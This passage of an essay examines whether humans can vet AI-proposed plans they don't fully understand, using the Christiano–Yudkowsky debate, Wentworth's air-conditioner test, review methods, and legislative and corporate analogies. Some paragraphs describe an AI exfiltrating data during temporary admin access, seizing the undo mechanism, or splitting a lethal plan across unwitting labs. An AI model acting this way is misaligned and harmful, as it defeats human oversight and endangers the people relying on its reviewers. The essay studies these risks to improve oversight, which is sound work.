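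Christiano expects people to be able to try most of what AIs propose. He expects early powerful AIs to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would at first involve many people. He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because safe AIs could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. Yudkowsky thinks such modest steps would not stop another developer from building a lethal AI within months or a few years. They therefore disagree about how AI companies and governments will behave, as well as about how well people can check plans.

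Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is probably the best rejoinder to Christiano. He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects the same problem in research that people delegate to AI.

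Wentworth had tested one such product himself, a portable air conditioner. A model with one hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm air leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outside air to carry the heat away. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), Wentworth reports that he had expected a second hose to increase the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%. Christiano had predicted 33–43%. The measured increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

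Both had chosen a poor measure. Even with the machine off, the room was 13.1°F (7.3°C) cooler than outdoors, probably because of cool neighbouring rooms. With the fan on high, one hose made the room 2.6°F cooler than it was with the machine off, and two hoses made it 5.1°F cooler, about twice the effect. Wentworth warns readers to be suspicious of this comparison because he chose it after seeing the results.

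The episode partly supports both men. They had thought carefully about a simple machine and still picked a measure that mostly missed what they wanted to know. But Wentworth saw what had gone wrong because he could switch the machine off and measure again. He believes repeated attempts will mostly not fix the most serious problems with AI, because people have to notice a problem before they can fix it.

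People sometimes can't tell what caused a failure, even in hindsight. Wentworth describes an expensive project that gets one attempt and succeeds only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. The project fails, and the worker who built one small connector can't tell whether the connector was the cause.

One reader objected that the one-hose air conditioner had done its job by cooling the room to a comfortable temperature. That is a fair defence if the hidden flaw is wasted electricity, but not if the machine slowly poisons its owner.

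### An air conditioner in a medieval shed

In the 2015 version of the thought experiment, the people see only a sketch of the device, and nobody runs it or explains it. Real reviewers would ask for more. Suppose a visitor brings a thirteenth-century town council a working air conditioner and a water wheel to power it, and the council runs it in a shed for a month.

The council could learn a lot without knowing any physics. They could put butter in this shed and in an identical one next door, and see which melts first. They would notice hot air coming out of the back, and if they turned the device so that both ends were inside, the shed would get warmer. Hens kept in the shed would show whether the air was quickly harmful. If they stopped the water wheel, the cooling would stop too. If they ran twenty devices in twenty sheds for a month and none broke down, they could be fairly confident that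 no more than about 14% of such devices would break down in their first month.

A month's test of a refrigerator in a draughty shed would probably not reveal a slow leak. Mental Floss reports that traditional refrigerators posed little risk while they stayed sealed, but that their moving parts often wore out the seal and released dangerous gas. A month is too short for much wear, and a draughty shed would disperse gas that could kill people in a closed bedroom. Tasting Table's *Albert Einstein Designed A Revolutionary Appliance. Why Isn't It In Our Kitchens?* reports that Einstein, in Berlin in 1926, read about a whole family who died in their sleep because their refrigerator leaked. He and the physicist Leo Szilard designed one without moving parts, so people no longer had to predict when those parts would wear out the seal.

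The council could do better if someone told them what to look for. They don't need to know why the air comes out cold to understand that the box contains a poisonous gas and that its seals wear out. They could then run one device for years, inspect its seals and weigh it regularly, since losing enough gas would make it lighter. None of this would reveal whether the gas might cause damage high in the atmosphere, as CFCs did, or how cheap cooling would change where people choose to live.

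Now suppose the device works only if every household in the world starts using it on the same day, and nobody can switch it off afterwards. The council could still test the gas on hens and the pump on a bench, but not the whole plan. If the device kills one household in a thousand each year, a one-year trial in twenty sheds would have only about a 2% chance of revealing the danger (1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02). The world then had roughly 400 million people in perhaps 80 million households, so about 80,000 households would die each year.

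People would also find it harder to work out what had happened. If harvests failed the following summer, they would have no country without the devices to compare with. And if the council thought there was a 1% chance that the design had a fatal flaw, running the full plan would mean taking that chance with everyone's lives, whereas the trial would risk only a few sheds.

Yudkowsky assumes that a pivotal act would be like the worldwide plan. He writes that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. His conclusion seems right for a worldwide plan that people can carry out only once, if they have no reason to trust the AI that produced it. He hasn't shown that it holds for plans they can first try on a small scale, such as in a shed.

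### Approving a plan without fully understanding it

Many plans fall between these two cases. Reviewers can often make such a plan safer by changing it, even when they can't understand it any better.

| Method | What the reviewer must still know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take reversible steps | Whether undoing a step restores everything important, and whether anyone will notice harm in time | Some effects are permanent, or the AI gains control of the undo |
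| Limit resources and reach | Every route by which effects could spread | Something small multiplies, or escapes by an unknown route |
| Split the plan | How the parts work together | Each part is harmless but the combination isn't |
| Prefer familiar parts | How each part has behaved, and in what conditions | Old parts interact in new ways, or conditions change |
| Refuse the rest | What will happen without the plan | Somebody else carries it out, or doing nothing is worse |

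The manager whose AI has proposed a forty-step reorganization of the company's computers could use any of these. One reversible step would be to grant the AI administrator rights for one night. The manager would need a method of withdrawing them that the AI can't interfere with, and should test it beforehand. Even then, the AI could copy customers' records to an outside machine during the night, and withdrawing its rights in the morning would not retrieve the copies.

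Reversibility also helps only if someone notices the harm in time to undo it. Christiano accepts that many bad actions may have no recognizable consequences for many years, and that by the time the consequences appear, the world may be too complex for people to judge whether those consequences are good or bad.

Limits on resources and reach don't require the manager to predict what the AI will do. The manager could restrict it to five machines with no internet connection. If it ruined all five, the company would lose only those machines and whatever was on them. Limits on quantity are much less useful for things that multiply, such as a computer program that can copy itself. In 1859 Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Australia for hunting, and their descendants overran much of the continent.

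Splitting the plan lets specialists examine the parts they understand. If they judge each of the forty steps correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they judge all forty correctly is about 67% (0.99^40). Even then, they could miss a danger that comes from a combination of steps. For example, step 7 might copy all passwords into the nightly backup, which is sensible if the backup stays in the building. If step 23 moves the backups to an outside supplier because its reviewer assumes they contain no passwords, the supplier receives every password, so somebody has to consider the two steps together.

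In Yudkowsky's best-known disaster scenario, an AI exploits this kind of division. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins, which form the first stage of a microscopic factory. Each laboratory handles one order, and the person who mixes the proteins doesn't know that an AI is involved. Nobody knows whether such a factory is feasible, but the scenario shows how several people could each approve a small part of a plan they would never have approved as a whole.

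Reviewers can also ask for a plan made of familiar parts. The people in the eleventh century could reject the air conditioner and ask for cooling by river water instead. They know what water does to walls and floors, and roughly what happens when a channel leaks. The house would be less cool, which is one form of the legibility tax. Familiar parts can still have surprising effects when combined, as the two Amazon sellers' simple pricing rules did.

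These methods work better together. For example, the manager could have the AI use only well-known repair tools, on five isolated machines, for one night. The methods become harder to use as a plan gets bigger, because a plan that has to change the whole world can't be limited to a few isolated machines.

Reviewers can always refuse a plan they can't make safe in any of these ways. Yudkowsky objects that a system that merely does nothing dangerous, which he compares to a sponge, won't prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. Refusal makes most sense when the harm would be permanent and little would be lost by waiting. If reviewers expect a competitor to carry out the same plan, they have a reason to seek rules that also bind the competitor, but no reason to believe the plan is safe.

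### Legislatures and boards

Legislatures regularly approve plans that few of their members fully understand. No member of a parliament can trace every effect of a thousand-page budget. Members rely on committees that specialize in parts of it, on officials who have run similar programmes, and on opponents who have reason to publicize its faults. If the budget works badly, they can change it the following year.

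Legislators sometimes make a law temporary because they are unsure of it. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. Those 14 may have proved useful, but people also get used to a measure and start to depend on it, so a reversible step can become permanent without anyone planning it.

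Company directors also approve mergers and factories that they couldn't have designed. The law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers and on carefully chosen experts. This is reasonable because the experts usually understand their parts of the plan, and other experts can check their work. The directors also know how similar mergers have turned out.

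An AI's plan may have none of these advantages. If it relies on facts that no person knows, reviewers have no human expert to consult, and if it is the first of its kind, they have no record of similar plans. An official who misleads a committee risks dismissal or prison, but it isn't clear that any comparable threat would deter an AI. Carrying out a human plan also usually takes many people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist, whereas an AI could do much of that work itself.

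Human review often fails even with these advantages, as Yudkowsky's remark about an equally clever human suggests. In 1999 the directors of the energy company Enron, who had lawyers and auditors to advise them, allowed its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to run private partnerships that did business with the company. The partnerships helped hide Enron's losses and debts, and the company went bankrupt in 2001.

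Thousands of people lost their jobs and savings, but the damage was limited. Investigators could go through Enron's records, prosecutors sent Fastow to prison, and in 2002 Congress passed a law that made executives certify their companies' accounts. Other companies survived, so their directors could learn from Enron's mistake.
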